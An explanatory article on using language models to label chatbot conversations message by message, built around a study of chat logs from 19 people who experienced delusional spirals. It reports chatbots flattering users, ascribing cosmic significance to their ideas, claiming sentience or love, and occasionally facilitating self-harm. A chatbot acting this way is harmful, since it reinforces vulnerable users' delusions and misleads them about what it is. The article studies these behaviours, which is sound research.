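# Labelling chatbot conversations message by message, and using language models as the annotators

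## What it means to label chatbot conversations message by message

To label a conversation message by message, a researcher reads each message from the user or the chatbot and records which behaviours on a fixed list it shows. Researchers who study harm from chatbots count these labels to learn, for example, how often a chatbot flatters its user or how it replies when someone mentions suicide. The reading is slow, and since about 2023 researchers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs), the same kind of system that runs the chatbots, to do it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to label the chat logs, 391,562 messages in total, of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot.

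### A labelled exchange

In an invented exchange, a user writes that they stayed up late working on their idea about tides, and asks, "Do you think it's any good?" The chatbot replies, "It's more than good. People will look back on tonight as the night oceanography changed, and I feel lucky to have been here." The user thanks it and asks it to check the spelling in their notes. The chatbot replies that it has corrected four words.

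That makes four messages. Each behaviour on the researcher's list is called a code, and three of the codes that Moore and colleagues wrote show how the labelling works. One covers messages in which the chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and the chatbot's first reply clearly does this. Another covers messages in which the chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient. The definition includes emotions that the chatbot attributes to itself, so the same reply also gets this code because it contains "I feel lucky".

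A third code applies to user messages that imply the chatbot is sentient. Most coders would probably not apply it to "Do you think it's any good?", because the definition excludes mental verbs with a merely metaphorical or technical role, as in "Do you understand what I am saying?" The spelling request and its answer show none of the three behaviours.

Rules like that exclusion go in the codebook, which lists every code with its definition, what to include and exclude, and examples. Without the rule, two careful readers could easily disagree about how to label "Do you think".

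An LLM annotator is a language model used as a coder. It receives the description of a code and a message, often with a few earlier messages for context, and returns a label. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes this as text completion. The model produces the most likely continuation of the instructions and the text, in this case a label, which may not be correct. In the Moore study, the annotator returned a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted a score at or above a cutoff (seven for most codes) as a yes. A message that gets a yes is called a flagged message.

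### Four outcomes of a yes/no label

To find the annotator's mistakes, researchers need something to compare its labels with. Usually this is the human majority label, the answer that most of several human coders gave. Treat that answer as the truth for now. A flagged message is then either a true positive (the behaviour is there) or a false positive (it is not), and an unflagged message is either a true negative or a false negative, which is a case the annotator missed. Here are invented figures for one code and 1,000 chatbot messages:

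| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 80 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 910 (true negatives) | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that show the behaviour according to the reference label, here 40 of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of messages showing the behaviour that were flagged, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Prevalence is the share of all messages that show the behaviour, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Researchers also compute prevalence over conversations or users. The annotator flagged 8% of the messages, so reporting that figure as the prevalence would overstate it by 60%.

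Accuracy alone hides all this. The annotator got 950 of 1,000 labels right, but an annotator that answered no every time would have got the same number right.

Precision depends on how common the behaviour is as well as on the annotator. Suppose the behaviour occurs in only 5 of the 1,000 messages, and the annotator still catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags about 4% of the rest. It produces 4 correct flags and about 42 false ones, so precision falls below 10%. A precision figure from one set of conversations therefore may not hold in another.

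Measuring precision takes much less work than measuring recall. Moore and colleagues read all 133 messages that their annotator had flagged as a user expressing violent thoughts and confirmed 82 of them, a precision of 62%. Measuring recall would mean reading the messages that the annotator did not flag, and almost none of those would contain such a rare behaviour.

Human coders disagree too, and raw agreement overstates their reliability just as accuracy overstates the annotator's performance. Two coders who each answer no 95% of the time will agree on about nine messages in ten even if they label at random. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers use Cohen's kappa for two annotators and Fleiss' kappa for more.

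### Where the transcripts come from

Chat logs are private, which limits who can study what. Some users donate theirs, and a donated log can cover months of one person's conversations. The donor can often explain what was happening in their life at the time. But few people donate, and those who do are self-selected.

Researchers can also use public collections. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built one, *WildChat*, by offering free access to chatbots running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them collect and share the transcripts. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. The conversations averaged two and a half rounds of request and reply, and fewer than 4% went past ten. Users needed no account, so researchers have only a scrambled internet address and some browser details for following one person over time.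 This makes WildChat poorly suited to studying a belief that grew over weeks.

The dataset contains plenty of toxic material, and Zhao and colleagues' measurements show how limited a single detector's recall can be. They ran two automatic detectors over the users' messages. One flagged 8.1% and the other 6.1%, but both flagged the same message only 3.7% of the time. When the researchers checked by hand messages that only one detector had flagged, most were toxic, so each detector had missed many toxic messages that the other caught.

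Which conversations researchers remove before labelling matters as much as how they label the rest. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew 100,000 conversations from the English part of WildChat, after dropping those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. That filter may suit a study of everyday failures, but it would remove much of the material a study of harm needs.

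Company logs are the hardest for outsiders to obtain. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that could not be released, so it repeated its analyses on a later and larger version of WildChat. It kept only the WildChat conversations from before September 2024, because the later data showed huge spikes in daily traffic, much of it apparently not conversation. AI companies publish some figures of their own. Moore and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were "affective", meaning that people came for things like emotional support, advice or companionship. Outsiders cannot relabel those conversations with a different codebook to see whether the figure holds.

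### From newspapers to language models

Labelling conversations message by message grew out of content analysis. Social scientists began using content analysis widely in the early twentieth century, when newspapers began to print more than anyone could read closely. They sorted passages into categories and counted the passages in each. Codebooks come from this tradition, as does having at least two people code the same text independently.

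Linguists applied the idea to conversation. In 1997 eight graduate students spent three months labelling 205,000 utterances from 1,155 telephone calls between strangers. They gave each utterance one of 42 "dialogue acts", such as a yes-no question, an apology or an "uh-huh", and agreed on 84% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.80. Stolcke, Ries and colleagues, in *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* (2000), trained a statistical program on most of these labels, and it chose the right act 71% of the time when given written transcripts. That scheme gives every utterance exactly one act, but codes for harmful behaviour usually overlap, as in the exchange about tides, so each code needs its own yes or no.

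A program of that kind had to learn from many hand-labelled examples. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could work from the written instructions alone. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli gave it the codebooks they had written for their research assistants and had it label 6,183 tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by the author's stance. They gave the same instructions to crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Measured against the research assistants' labels, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) lists similar results, including Törnberg's finding that GPT-4 outperformed human annotators on political tweets.

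The Gilardi study's results are weaker than its title suggests. Even on the simple task of judging whether a text was relevant, ChatGPT's accuracy was 59% to 83%, depending on the dataset. The researchers computed accuracy only on texts where both research assistants had agreed, which leaves out the hard cases. ChatGPT's labels also matched across repeated runs more often than the assistants' labels matched each other, but a model can consistently repeat the same mistake.

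Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) replied within months in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*. They had GPT-4 redo 27 labelling tasks from published social science, using datasets that were not openly available so that the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Median accuracy was 85%, but on nine of the tasks either precision or recall fell below 50%, and on the worst task precision was about 3%. They concluded that researchers must check the model against human labels for every task.

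The models in these studies are now outdated. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) tested 59 models on sorting 1,000 short posts about academic research into five categories. The best cheap models matched the reference labels 97 to 99% of the time, far more often than the model Gilardi and colleagues had used. However, the posts were synthetic, and Haman kept only those on which three leading models had agreed, so the test covered clear cases.

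*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) examines unclear cases. The three researchers and 13 language models applied the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies, 100 texts from each. All but the oldest model agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another, and the disagreements were largely over texts that also divided the researchers. When the researchers rewrote one vague codebook, agreement rose sharply among them and for most of the recent models too. They had deliberately not trained together or discussed hard cases, and they note that a trained team would probably have set a higher standard for the models.

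A good recent model applies a clear codebook about as well as a careful but untrained person does, so whether it beats a crowd worker is no longer an interesting question. Mistakes at that level can still spoil a finding. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks with many plausible choices of model and settings, and errors in the labels led to a wrong statistical conclusion in 31 to 50% of cases, even with highly capable models. Political texts are also quite different from a message in the middle of a months-long private conversation, which may only make sense to someone who has read what came before.

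### The Moore study

Moore and colleagues studied such conversations in a paper they presented at the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). They wanted to know what users and chatbots say to each other as the user becomes delusional, which until then the public knew mainly from press reports and lawsuits.

From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers ran an online survey in which people who felt a chatbot had harmed them could describe what happened and upload their chats. They also received logs, with identifying details already removed, through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred some of the participants. The researchers excluded logs in languages other than English, files they could not easily parse, and logs without any sign of delusion. Every remaining log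 therefore shows delusional thinking, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common such thinking is among chatbot users in general.

Nineteen users remained, with 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. One user supplied 121,415 messages, nearly a third of the total, and another supplied only 125. Where the log recorded the model, it was mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o.

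The researchers had to choose which messages to include, because ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree. A new branch starts when a user edits an earlier message or asks for a new reply and continues from there. The researchers followed one branch through each tree and dropped the rest.

Their codebook, which they developed by reading the logs and revising over several rounds, has 28 codes. Eighteen apply to the chatbot's messages and ten to the user's:

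| Subject of the codes | Chatbot | User | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (flattering or siding with the user) | 6 | 0 | claims that others admire the user |
| Relationship | 2 | 2 | expresses romantic interest |
| Delusional content | 4 | 4 | claims or implies that the chatbot is sentient |
| Mental health | 0 | 2 | user says they feel isolated |
| Self-harm and violence | 6 | 2 | chatbot discourages self-harm |

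The researchers say they could not feasibly label everything by hand, and a rough calculation supports this. If users and chatbots wrote about equally many messages, applying the 28 codes would require about 5.5 million separate yes/no decisions. At the pace of the eight students who labelled the telephone calls, this would take nearly seven years, even with only one person reading each message.

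The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label each message, using the three messages before it as context. To check how reliable the model's labels were, they labelled a sample of 560 items themselves, 20 for each code.

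## How researchers build categories for harmful behaviour

Little earlier research described what users and chatbots say to each other as a delusion grows, so Moore and colleagues had to write their own codes, starting with 53 and ending with 28. Two other teams published codebooks in 2026 for conversations on companion apps, where people talk to a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, which has 49 codes for the ways users rely on a companion and the harm that may follow. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the AI Companion Vulnerability-Response Taxonomy, which has 12 codes, five for the user's state and seven for the chatbot's response. Both teams worked with conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika but categorised them quite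 differently.

All three teams drafted codes, tried them on real messages and rewrote the ones that caused problems. They differed in where their drafts came from and in what they gave up to make the codes usable.

### Where the first draft comes from

Moore and colleagues started mainly from the conversations. Five of them read samples from the logs and the same three complete logs, the only complete ones they had at the time, then compared the themes they had noticed. Guided by a psychiatrist on the team, they then compared these themes with existing psychiatric knowledge about delusions. For ideas, they looked at the diagnostic criteria for psychotic disorders and at two questionnaires that clinicians use to rate symptoms, the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale and the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale.

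The codebook's code for messages in which the chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user draws on the psychiatric concept of grandiose delusions. But any evidence that the clinical scales are reliable does not show that the codes are, because a clinician rates a whole person, usually after an interview, while a coder judges one message.

The team chose codes from the candidates partly for how worrying the behaviour was and partly for how often it occurred, so the final list includes very different behaviours. The LLM annotator flagged 106 chatbot messages for facilitating self-harm and 134,628 for offering encouragement or affirmation.

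Nguyen and colleagues searched for research on reliance and attachment to chatbots, screened 417 papers and kept 44. To be included, a paper had to describe something a reader could observe in a conversation. When a paper described an inner state, the team looked for behaviour that would show it. For "dependence", this was a user turning to the chatbot for comfort. The process produced 14 codes for behaviour related to emotional overreliance. A separate search on harm in relationships, both between people and with AI, yielded 69 papers and 35 codes for harm.

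Researchers who draw their codes from the literature are less likely to miss harms that others have already found, but some of those codes may never be used. Of the 35 harm codes, 13 never occurred in the 114 transcripts that the team labelled, including depression and violation of privacy. These harms may have been absent, or they may leave no trace in a chat. A list built by reading chat logs can miss harms, because it contains only what the readers noticed in the logs they had.

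Chu and colleagues combined the two approaches. They drafted a codebook from clinical research and earlier studies of chatbots, then added codes as they read. After settling on the categories, they compared them with earlier schemes to see which had a precedent. Of the seven categories for chatbot responses, only agreement with a user's belief and the catch-all category had no close match.

### Trying the draft on real messages

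A definition that seems clear in a meeting often fails on messages that are hard to classify. To find these failures, two or more people label the same messages separately and compare their labels. Some disagreements occur because one person misread the message. Others occur because the definition's wording allows both labels, or because two codes overlap. In those cases, the team can add a rule or merge, split or drop codes.

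Two members of Chu and colleagues' team coded 1,000 messages in ten rounds of 100, meeting with the team after each round. They found that finer categories lowered agreement between coders, so they settled for broad ones. One covers any chatbot message that challenges the user, sets a boundary or refers the user to outside help. Coders may agree more easily on this category than on three narrower ones, but the three behaviours mean different things for a person in distress.

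The researchers later relabelled every message in this category. For GPT-4.1, whose users they had followed for four weeks, 54% were referrals and only 17% were real challenges. For Character.AI, 64% were challenges. The category's share of GPT-4.1's messages rose from about 1% in the first week to 2.5% in the fourth, but challenges made up just 8% of the increase. This breakdown of the increase is rough because the category had only 21 messages in the first week. Even so, the merged figure alone could have misled readers into thinking that the chatbot was challenging its users much more often.

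Researchers usually say they stop when they reach saturation, meaning that further reading no longer changes the list of categories. Moore and colleagues give this as their aim but report no measure of it. In *Programming by Chat*, a study of programmers' messages to coding assistants, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the rule checkable by counting how many subcategories they added or substantially revised in each round. They stopped after the fourth round, when the count had fallen from nine to five, one and then zero.

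A count of zero means only that a behaviour was not found in the conversations studied. Moore and colleagues' logs came from 19 people who felt harmed, most of whom talked to the same model. Another group of users, or a newer chatbot, could show behaviour for which the list has no code.

### What the codes describe

| Codebook | Main starting point | Subject of the codes | Number of codes | Labels per message |
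|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Chat logs, with ideas from clinical scales | What the chatbot and the user say | 28 | Any number |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Published research | The user's reliance on the chatbot, and harm linked to it | 14 + 35 | Any number |
| Chu and colleagues | Published research, then 1,000 messages | The user's state and the chatbot's response | 5 + 7 | One main label |

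A high count can mean different things depending on whether the code describes the chatbot's behaviour or the user's. Nguyen and colleagues contrast their list with an earlier one in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which classifies harmful behaviour by the chatbot. If a chatbot often does something on that list, the company that runs it has a problem to fix. If many users confide in a companion, the app's design could be the cause, but lonely people may also have sought the app out.

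Nguyen and colleagues also separate the user's behaviour from its consequences. Someone can be attached to a chatbot without coming to harm, and the team wanted to find out how often attachment and harm occur together. Coders could therefore record a harm only if the conversation linked it to the chatbot. For example, they would not record a user's sadness about losing a job if the user had only told the chatbot about it.

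That distinction is hard to apply in practice. In one of the paper's examples of sadness as a harm, a user asks a dating-coach chatbot why they always feel like crying when they talk about their own cheating. The guilt seems to come from the affair, although talking to the chatbot may have brought it out.

One of the harm codes also repeats a behaviour code. The behaviour "emotional dependence" is defined as relying on the AI for emotional support, comfort or closeness. The harm "dependency" is defined as relying on the conversational partner for emotional or practical support, which becomes a potential problem when it is excessive. Dependency was the second most common harm. It was also the harm that occurred most often together with emotional dependence, but the definitions alone would produce much of that co-occurrence.

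Chu and colleagues pair each user message with the chatbot's reply because the same reply can be fine after one message and poor after another. With five user states and seven response types, they can work out, for example, how often a platform gives advice when a user is in distress. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) apply the same idea to harm in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They judge each reply from Replika against the message before it, because validating someone's feelings may be supportive in a harmless exchange and dangerous in a risky one. A language model played the users, following profiles of people with conditions such as depression or an eating disorder, so the researchers knew what made each user vulnerable, whereas someone coding real logs often doesn't know how vulnerable the user is.

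All these codebooks differ from the lists of violations behind most safety tests. Nguyen and colleagues say these tests mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as requests for self-harm instructions, and whether its answers help anyone do harm. The chatbot that told its user people would look back on tonight as the night oceanography changed would pass such a test. Of Moore and colleagues' 28 codes, the two for facilitating self-harm and violence would fit most easily on such a list. Others record good responses, such as discouraging self-harm. A list of violations would leave these out, but researchers need them to measure how often a chatbot responded well.

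### One definition, rule by rule

Moore and colleagues' code for a chatbot that "implies or claims it is sentient" shows how much work the rules do. Each row below is one rule from the definition:

| Rule | Example in the codebook | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Include claims to have mental or emotional states, or to be conscious or alive | "I'm self-aware" | Covers the plain cases |
| Include questions that assume or suggest such states | "Do I feel angry?" | Catches a chatbot that wonders about its feelings without asserting any |
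| Include emotions and intentions that the chatbot attributes to itself | "I love you" | Catches sentences that never mention sentience |
| Exclude mental states of anyone else | None | Keeps out remarks about how the user feels |
| Exclude technical descriptions | "I stored that in my memory" | Keeps out talk about how the software works |
| Exclude mental verbs with a merely metaphorical or technical role | "I do not know the answer" | Keeps out many routine replies |
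| Exclude language that is not between the user and the chatbot | A poem drafted for the user to send to someone else | Keeps out feelings the chatbot writes on another person's behalf |

Every definition in the codebook includes the last rule. Chatbots write a lot of text for other people to read, and without the rule, a love letter drafted for the user's girlfriend would count as the chatbot's own declaration of love.

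The codebook also gives examples of messages that do and do not qualify, up to 12 for each code, some with a reason. In one message that does not qualify, the chatbot calls itself "the lattice, the echo, the spiral itself". The researchers judged that this mystical language was not clearly about mental states, and a separate code for metaphysical themes covers it.

The definition still leaves room for argument. It covers messages in which the chatbot "EXPLICITLY claims or implies" that it has mental states, and a coder may reasonably be unsure what counts as an explicit implication. A chatbot that says "I'd be happy to help" also presents a problem. It attributes an emotion to itself, so one rule includes the message, but the phrase is a stock courtesy with no real emotional content, so another rule could exclude it. A team that meets this case in trial coding can settle it by adding an example.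 If nobody notices it, each coder and the model will handle it independently.

### One label or several

In a single-label scheme, each message gets exactly one code, as in the old study of telephone calls. In a multi-label scheme, coders decide on each code separately, so a message can have several or none. Tang and colleagues chose multiple labels because programmers often do two things at once, such as pointing the assistant to a file and asking it to set up a database. Harmful behaviours also overlap. In one message, a chatbot pleads with the user not to sit alone with thoughts of self-harm. Moore and colleagues use this message as an example both of discouraging self-harm and of validating the feelings behind it.

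Chu and colleagues preferred single labels because they wanted to estimate the probability of each type of response to each type of user message, which is simplest if every reply falls into exactly one type. But many replies fit two, so the definitions need a rule for which type takes priority. If a chatbot says that something must be very hard and then suggests a breathing exercise, the reply counts as functional support. If it sympathises and then asks a question, the reply counts as probing. A reply counts as emotional validation only if the chatbot affirms the user's feelings and does nothing more.

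This changes what the results mean. When users described distress with no outside cause, Character.AI's rate of emotional validation was 11 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's. But GPT-4.1 gave far more advice in these situations, and it may have sympathised just as often before giving it. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that Character.AI was more sympathetic.

A coding scheme can also miss users' beliefs. Chu and colleagues have a code for significant beliefs, which they pair with the chatbot's agreement to detect sycophancy, but it applies only to beliefs stated without emotional charge. If a frightened user writes that the neighbours are watching through the walls, the message would probably get the code for distress, and the belief would go unrecorded.

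The two human coders could add a second label, which gives a rough idea of how much a single label leaves out. Their kappa was 0.66 when only first choices counted and 0.81 when a match with a second choice also counted. So much of their disagreement was over which of two suitable labels to put first.

Allowing several labels per message avoids this problem but makes totals harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues have separate harm codes for anger, sadness and loneliness, and another for negative emotions, whose definition lists all three. An angry message can therefore count twice in their total of 117 recorded harms. The number of messages or people with at least one harm is safer to quote.

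### Whether a code measures what its name says

Researchers can't observe sycophancy or overreliance directly, so they treat certain sentences as signs of them. Social scientists call the thing they are trying to measure a construct. Nguyen and colleagues cite Jacobs and Wallach, who stress the gap between a theoretical construct and the proxy used to measure it in a study. A code has construct validity if it measures the construct it is named after.

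Agreement between coders cannot establish that a category measures what it is meant to measure. Moore and colleagues count "I love you" from a chatbot as implying sentience, and two coders who know the rule will apply it the same way every time. The sentience code had some of the highest agreement between the human coders and the model, but that does not show whether "I love you" really amounts to a claim of sentience.

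A chatbot's declaration of love can arguably count as a claim to be sentient, since love is a feeling and a user who already suspects that the chatbot is conscious may well take the declaration as confirmation. But a reader who learns that chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages will probably picture statements like "I am self-aware". The figure combines such statements with affectionate phrases and doesn't show how many there are of each.

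The broad definition also makes codes overlap. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. Part of this link comes from the definitions, because a chatbot reply of "I love you too" gets both the romance code and the sentience code.

The sycophancy codes raise a larger problem because the most common one covers ordinary encouragement, such as "Great idea" and "You're on the right track", and emotional reassurance even without praise. On average across the participants, 65% of chatbot messages got this code. Another sycophancy code, for restating what the user said to show understanding, applied to 36%. Both behaviours are common in good teaching and in therapy. The codes closer to what most people would call sycophancy were less common than encouragement. The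 chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages, claimed that others admired the user in 3.6%, and dismissed contrary evidence in 2.7%.

The code counts encouragement regardless of what the chatbot is encouraging. "You're on the right track" is bad advice for someone who believes they have invented faster-than-light travel, but it would count equally if said to a participant drafting a job application. Moore and colleagues can reply that encouragement is harmful in these particular conversations. They cite psychological models in which a person's overvalued ideas are more likely to become delusions when others validate them uncritically. A stricter code could require that the praise be undeserved, but coders would then have to judge the physics or the business plan in every message. The researchers chose a behaviour that coders can see, though it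 is less closely connected to the construct they want to measure.

Moore and colleagues treat astrology inconsistently in their group of delusional codes. The code for delusional thinking excludes commonly held beliefs such as astrology and the major religions, but the group also includes a code for metaphysical themes, which covers astrology and souls. This is the most common chatbot code in the group, applied to 42% of chatbot messages. A message about star signs can therefore count towards their finding that more than 45% of all messages show signs of delusions.

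Two of the codes for users overlap almost completely. One covers users who imply that the chatbot is sentient. The other covers users who treat it as a person with rights or moral status, but its definition also includes nearly all of the sentience definition. The personhood code should therefore apply to almost every message that the sentience code does, except playful remarks, and to some others. Yet the model flagged fewer user messages for personhood (35,382) than for sentience (38,029), so it evidently applied the shared wording differently under the two codes. Because the codes overlap so much, the finding that every participant did both things is closer to one finding than two.

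Nguyen and colleagues face the same difficulty with overreliance. Their most frequent code, with 36% of all recorded instances, covers users who share something personal. In the codebook's example, a user says that their parents have been fighting and that it has been hard. People say this to friends and chatbots without relying on them too much. The researchers say that disclosure is not harmful in itself and that none of their codes proves a problem alone. But their main result is that 63% of transcripts contained at least one behaviour related to overreliance, and a single disclosure is enough for a transcript to count.

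In most of these cases the definition is reasonable, but the name implies more than the definition covers. Readers can avoid being misled by looking up the definition behind any figure for a group of codes, and researchers can help by reporting each code separately, as Moore and colleagues do in an appendix.

### Roleplay

Users of companion apps often write fiction with the chatbot, so a user who types "I will burn this city down" may be speaking as a character. The wording fits a code for violent thoughts, but the coder needs to know whether the user means it.

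Some researchers remove storytelling and roleplay before labelling. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of their 155 transcripts because they consisted only of storytelling, and labelled the remaining 114. Chu and colleagues also removed transcripts in which the user was a narrator or a fictional character. Neither filter removed all the roleplay. One of the 12 conversations in which Nguyen and colleagues found harm centres on a fictional break-up with a chatbot that plays the user's former partner. Chu and colleagues found that roleplay made up 66% of the leftover category for chatbot responses on Replika.

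Removing more would create a different problem, because a delusion can start in fiction. One of Moore and colleagues' participants was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and developed romantic feelings after it produced love letters. Another began by generating fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. A filter that discarded storytelling would remove the beginning of both conversations. There may also be no single message where the story turns into a belief.

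Moore and colleagues kept these conversations and instead wrote rules for handling roleplay, which vary by code. The codes for romantic interest include roleplay between the user and the chatbot, while the codes for violence exclude it. The codes for delusional thinking exclude sexual roleplay unless the speaker explicitly endorses a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot is sentient. The sentience codes have no rule about roleplay.

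Each choice makes some sense, since a romance acted out with a chatbot is still a kind of romance and a battle in a story hurts nobody. Together, though, they mean that a chatbot that says "I love you" while playing a lover on request counts as expressing romantic interest and as implying that it is sentient. The researchers say it took many rounds of revision to get the model to separate roleplay from sincere statements, and they list this among the tool's imperfections. Human coders who see only a message and the three before it may also be unable to tell the two apart if the story began fifty messages earlier.

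### Description and diagnosis

Moore and colleagues answer much of this criticism in advance. They say their codes describe what happened in these 19 people's conversations and cannot be used to classify a conversation as delusional or not. Several of the behaviours also occur in ordinary chats, and they warn against treating any of them as a unique sign of delusion. They also avoid the popular term "AI psychosis" and refer to delusions, which are a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

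This defence works well for the individual codes. Readers don't need a theory of delusion to use a count of how often the chatbots told these users that their ideas had cosmic importance. The defence works less well for groups with names like "delusional", which encourage the interpretation that the authors reject. The authors also go beyond description when they conclude that encouragement of grandeur and affectionate language are hallmarks of delusional conversations. A hallmark should be less common in other conversations, and the study has no ordinary conversations for comparison.

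The researchers also suggest that companies or regulators could use the tool to flag worrying conversations, but say false positives are still hard to avoid. Once a company acts on a flag, it is using the code to sort people, even if the researchers didn't intend that. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that calling a pattern overreliance relies on assumptions about how people should seek support, which may be unfair to those with few alternatives. A false alarm could also lead an app to interrupt a relationship that its user finds helpful.

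### Revising the codes until the model agrees

Moore and colleagues refined their codebook over three rounds. In each round, they labelled a sample of messages by hand, had an LLM label the same messages, and compared the labels. They then revised the codebook to address the disagreements.

Testing a codebook on a model exposes rules that the team understands but forgot to write down, because the model has only the written text to work from. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, political scientists rewrote a vague codebook and found that people also agreed more often afterwards.

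Agreement can rise for the wrong reason. Suppose the model keeps flagging "I'd be happy to help" as a claim of sentience and the human coders do not. The team could add the phrase to the examples that do not qualify, which would bring the model's labels closer to what the team meant. They could also decide that the model's label is right and start counting the phrase. Either change removes the disagreement and raises kappa, but the second changes what the code measures without changing its name, and readers can't tell that from the higher kappa.

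Researchers can start revising human labels to match the model's without noticing, because the model's answers are often plausible. When Moore and colleagues reviewed disagreements in their final sample, they found a message that the model had labelled a reflective summary and none of the three human coders had. They commented that the model was perhaps right, and that LLMs may be better than people at such categories. That may be true, but if researchers revise human judgements whenever the model's label seems convincing, those judgements are no longer an independent check on the model.

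If a team drops the codes that the model applies badly, the final list will reflect the model's abilities as well as the harms in the logs. When a list is cut from 53 codes to 28, a reader who sees only the final list cannot tell whether a missing code was dropped because it was rare, redundant or difficult for the model.

Tang and colleagues gave the model a smaller part. After a first round by hand, they had it provisionally label every message with the current codebook, including an "others" option under each main category. The researchers then read 40 messages from each subcategory and decided whether to revise the definitions. The model's labels determined which messages the researchers read, and the "others" option helped them find behaviour that the codebook had missed. Seeing the model's label first could still sway a reader, so it is better to hide it during this step.

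Nguyen and colleagues finished their codebook and had people label all the transcripts before they tested any model. Every model they tried then failed on two codes, which the researchers kept in the taxonomy: one for users who say they no longer need to talk to other people, and one for users who keep returning despite trying to stop. The two codes had only six examples between them, and a single message can rarely show the second pattern.

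## Choosing the unit: message, conversation or user

A chatbot can claim to love the user in a single sentence, but some behaviours, such as returning to a chatbot despite trying to stop, show up only over days or weeks. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to label each message, each conversation or each user, and then how to add up the labels. These choices can change the reported figure for the same transcripts from 10% to 63%.

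### What each unit shows and misses

The main argument against labelling individual messages is that harm can build up through replies that are harmless on their own. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a single supportive reply from a companion chatbot may be appropriate, while a long run of replies encouraging the user to withdraw from other people may deepen an unhealthy reliance. Chu and colleagues make a similar point about beliefs, which can harden when someone keeps confirming them.

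This argument is strongest when no single message shows any sign of the problem. If a chatbot never suggests talking to a friend, for example, there is no message to flag. If each reply does show a small sign, such as a word of encouragement, message labels can still reveal the build-up as, say, forty flags in a row.

The main argument for message labels is that they record who said what, and in which order. With them, a researcher can check whether a chatbot first raised the idea that it was sentient or only agreed after the user suggested it. A single label for the conversation, such as "discusses chatbot sentience", would be the same in both cases.

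A person or model that labels a whole conversation can see how it develops, such as when a chatbot agrees with a false belief for twenty messages and then corrects it. But one label on a conversation of 5,000 messages doesn't show how much of it was worrying. A label on a user covers all of that person's conversations and suits questions about how many people a problem affects. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, for example, reports OpenAI's estimates as shares of weekly users. To label users, researchers must link each person's conversations, which they can do only imperfectly in a public collection such as WildChat.

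The word "conversation" also means different things in different studies. ChatGPT users often start new conversations, and Moore and colleagues' 19 participants had 4,761 of them. On a companion app, one conversation can run for months. Nguyen and colleagues' 114 transcripts came from 110 people, so their per-conversation figures are close to per-user figures.

### How the unit changes the headline

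Nguyen and colleagues found behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of conversations but in only 9.8% of users' messages. The gap is mostly due to conversation length. If each user message independently had a 9.8% chance of showing such behaviour, a conversation with ten user messages would have a 64% chance of containing at least one instance, and a conversation with 23 would have about a 91% chance.

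The median participant in that dataset had 47 messages in total, roughly half of them their own. Even spacing would have produced a figure higher than the actual 63%, so the behaviours probably cluster in some people's conversations. The calculation also shows why the 63% is not comparable with a figure from a study of shorter conversations.

Rates for messages also give more weight to people with more messages, which is a problem when a few people supply most of the data. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, three of the 19 participants wrote or received about 57% of all messages. If a behaviour occurred in 60% of the messages in each of those three logs and in 20% of the messages in each of the other 16, its rate would be about 43% averaged over messages but about 26% averaged over participants.

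The first average describes the messages as a whole, and the second describes what happened to a typical participant. Moore and colleagues used the second for their main chart of how common each group of codes was. The choice seems to have made little difference for the most common code, encouragement. The average across participants was 65%, while the 134,628 flagged messages make up about 69% of the chatbots' messages, assuming that chatbots wrote half of the total. A drawback of averaging across participants is that the person with 125 messages counts as much as the person with 121,415, although the rate for the shorter log is much less certain.

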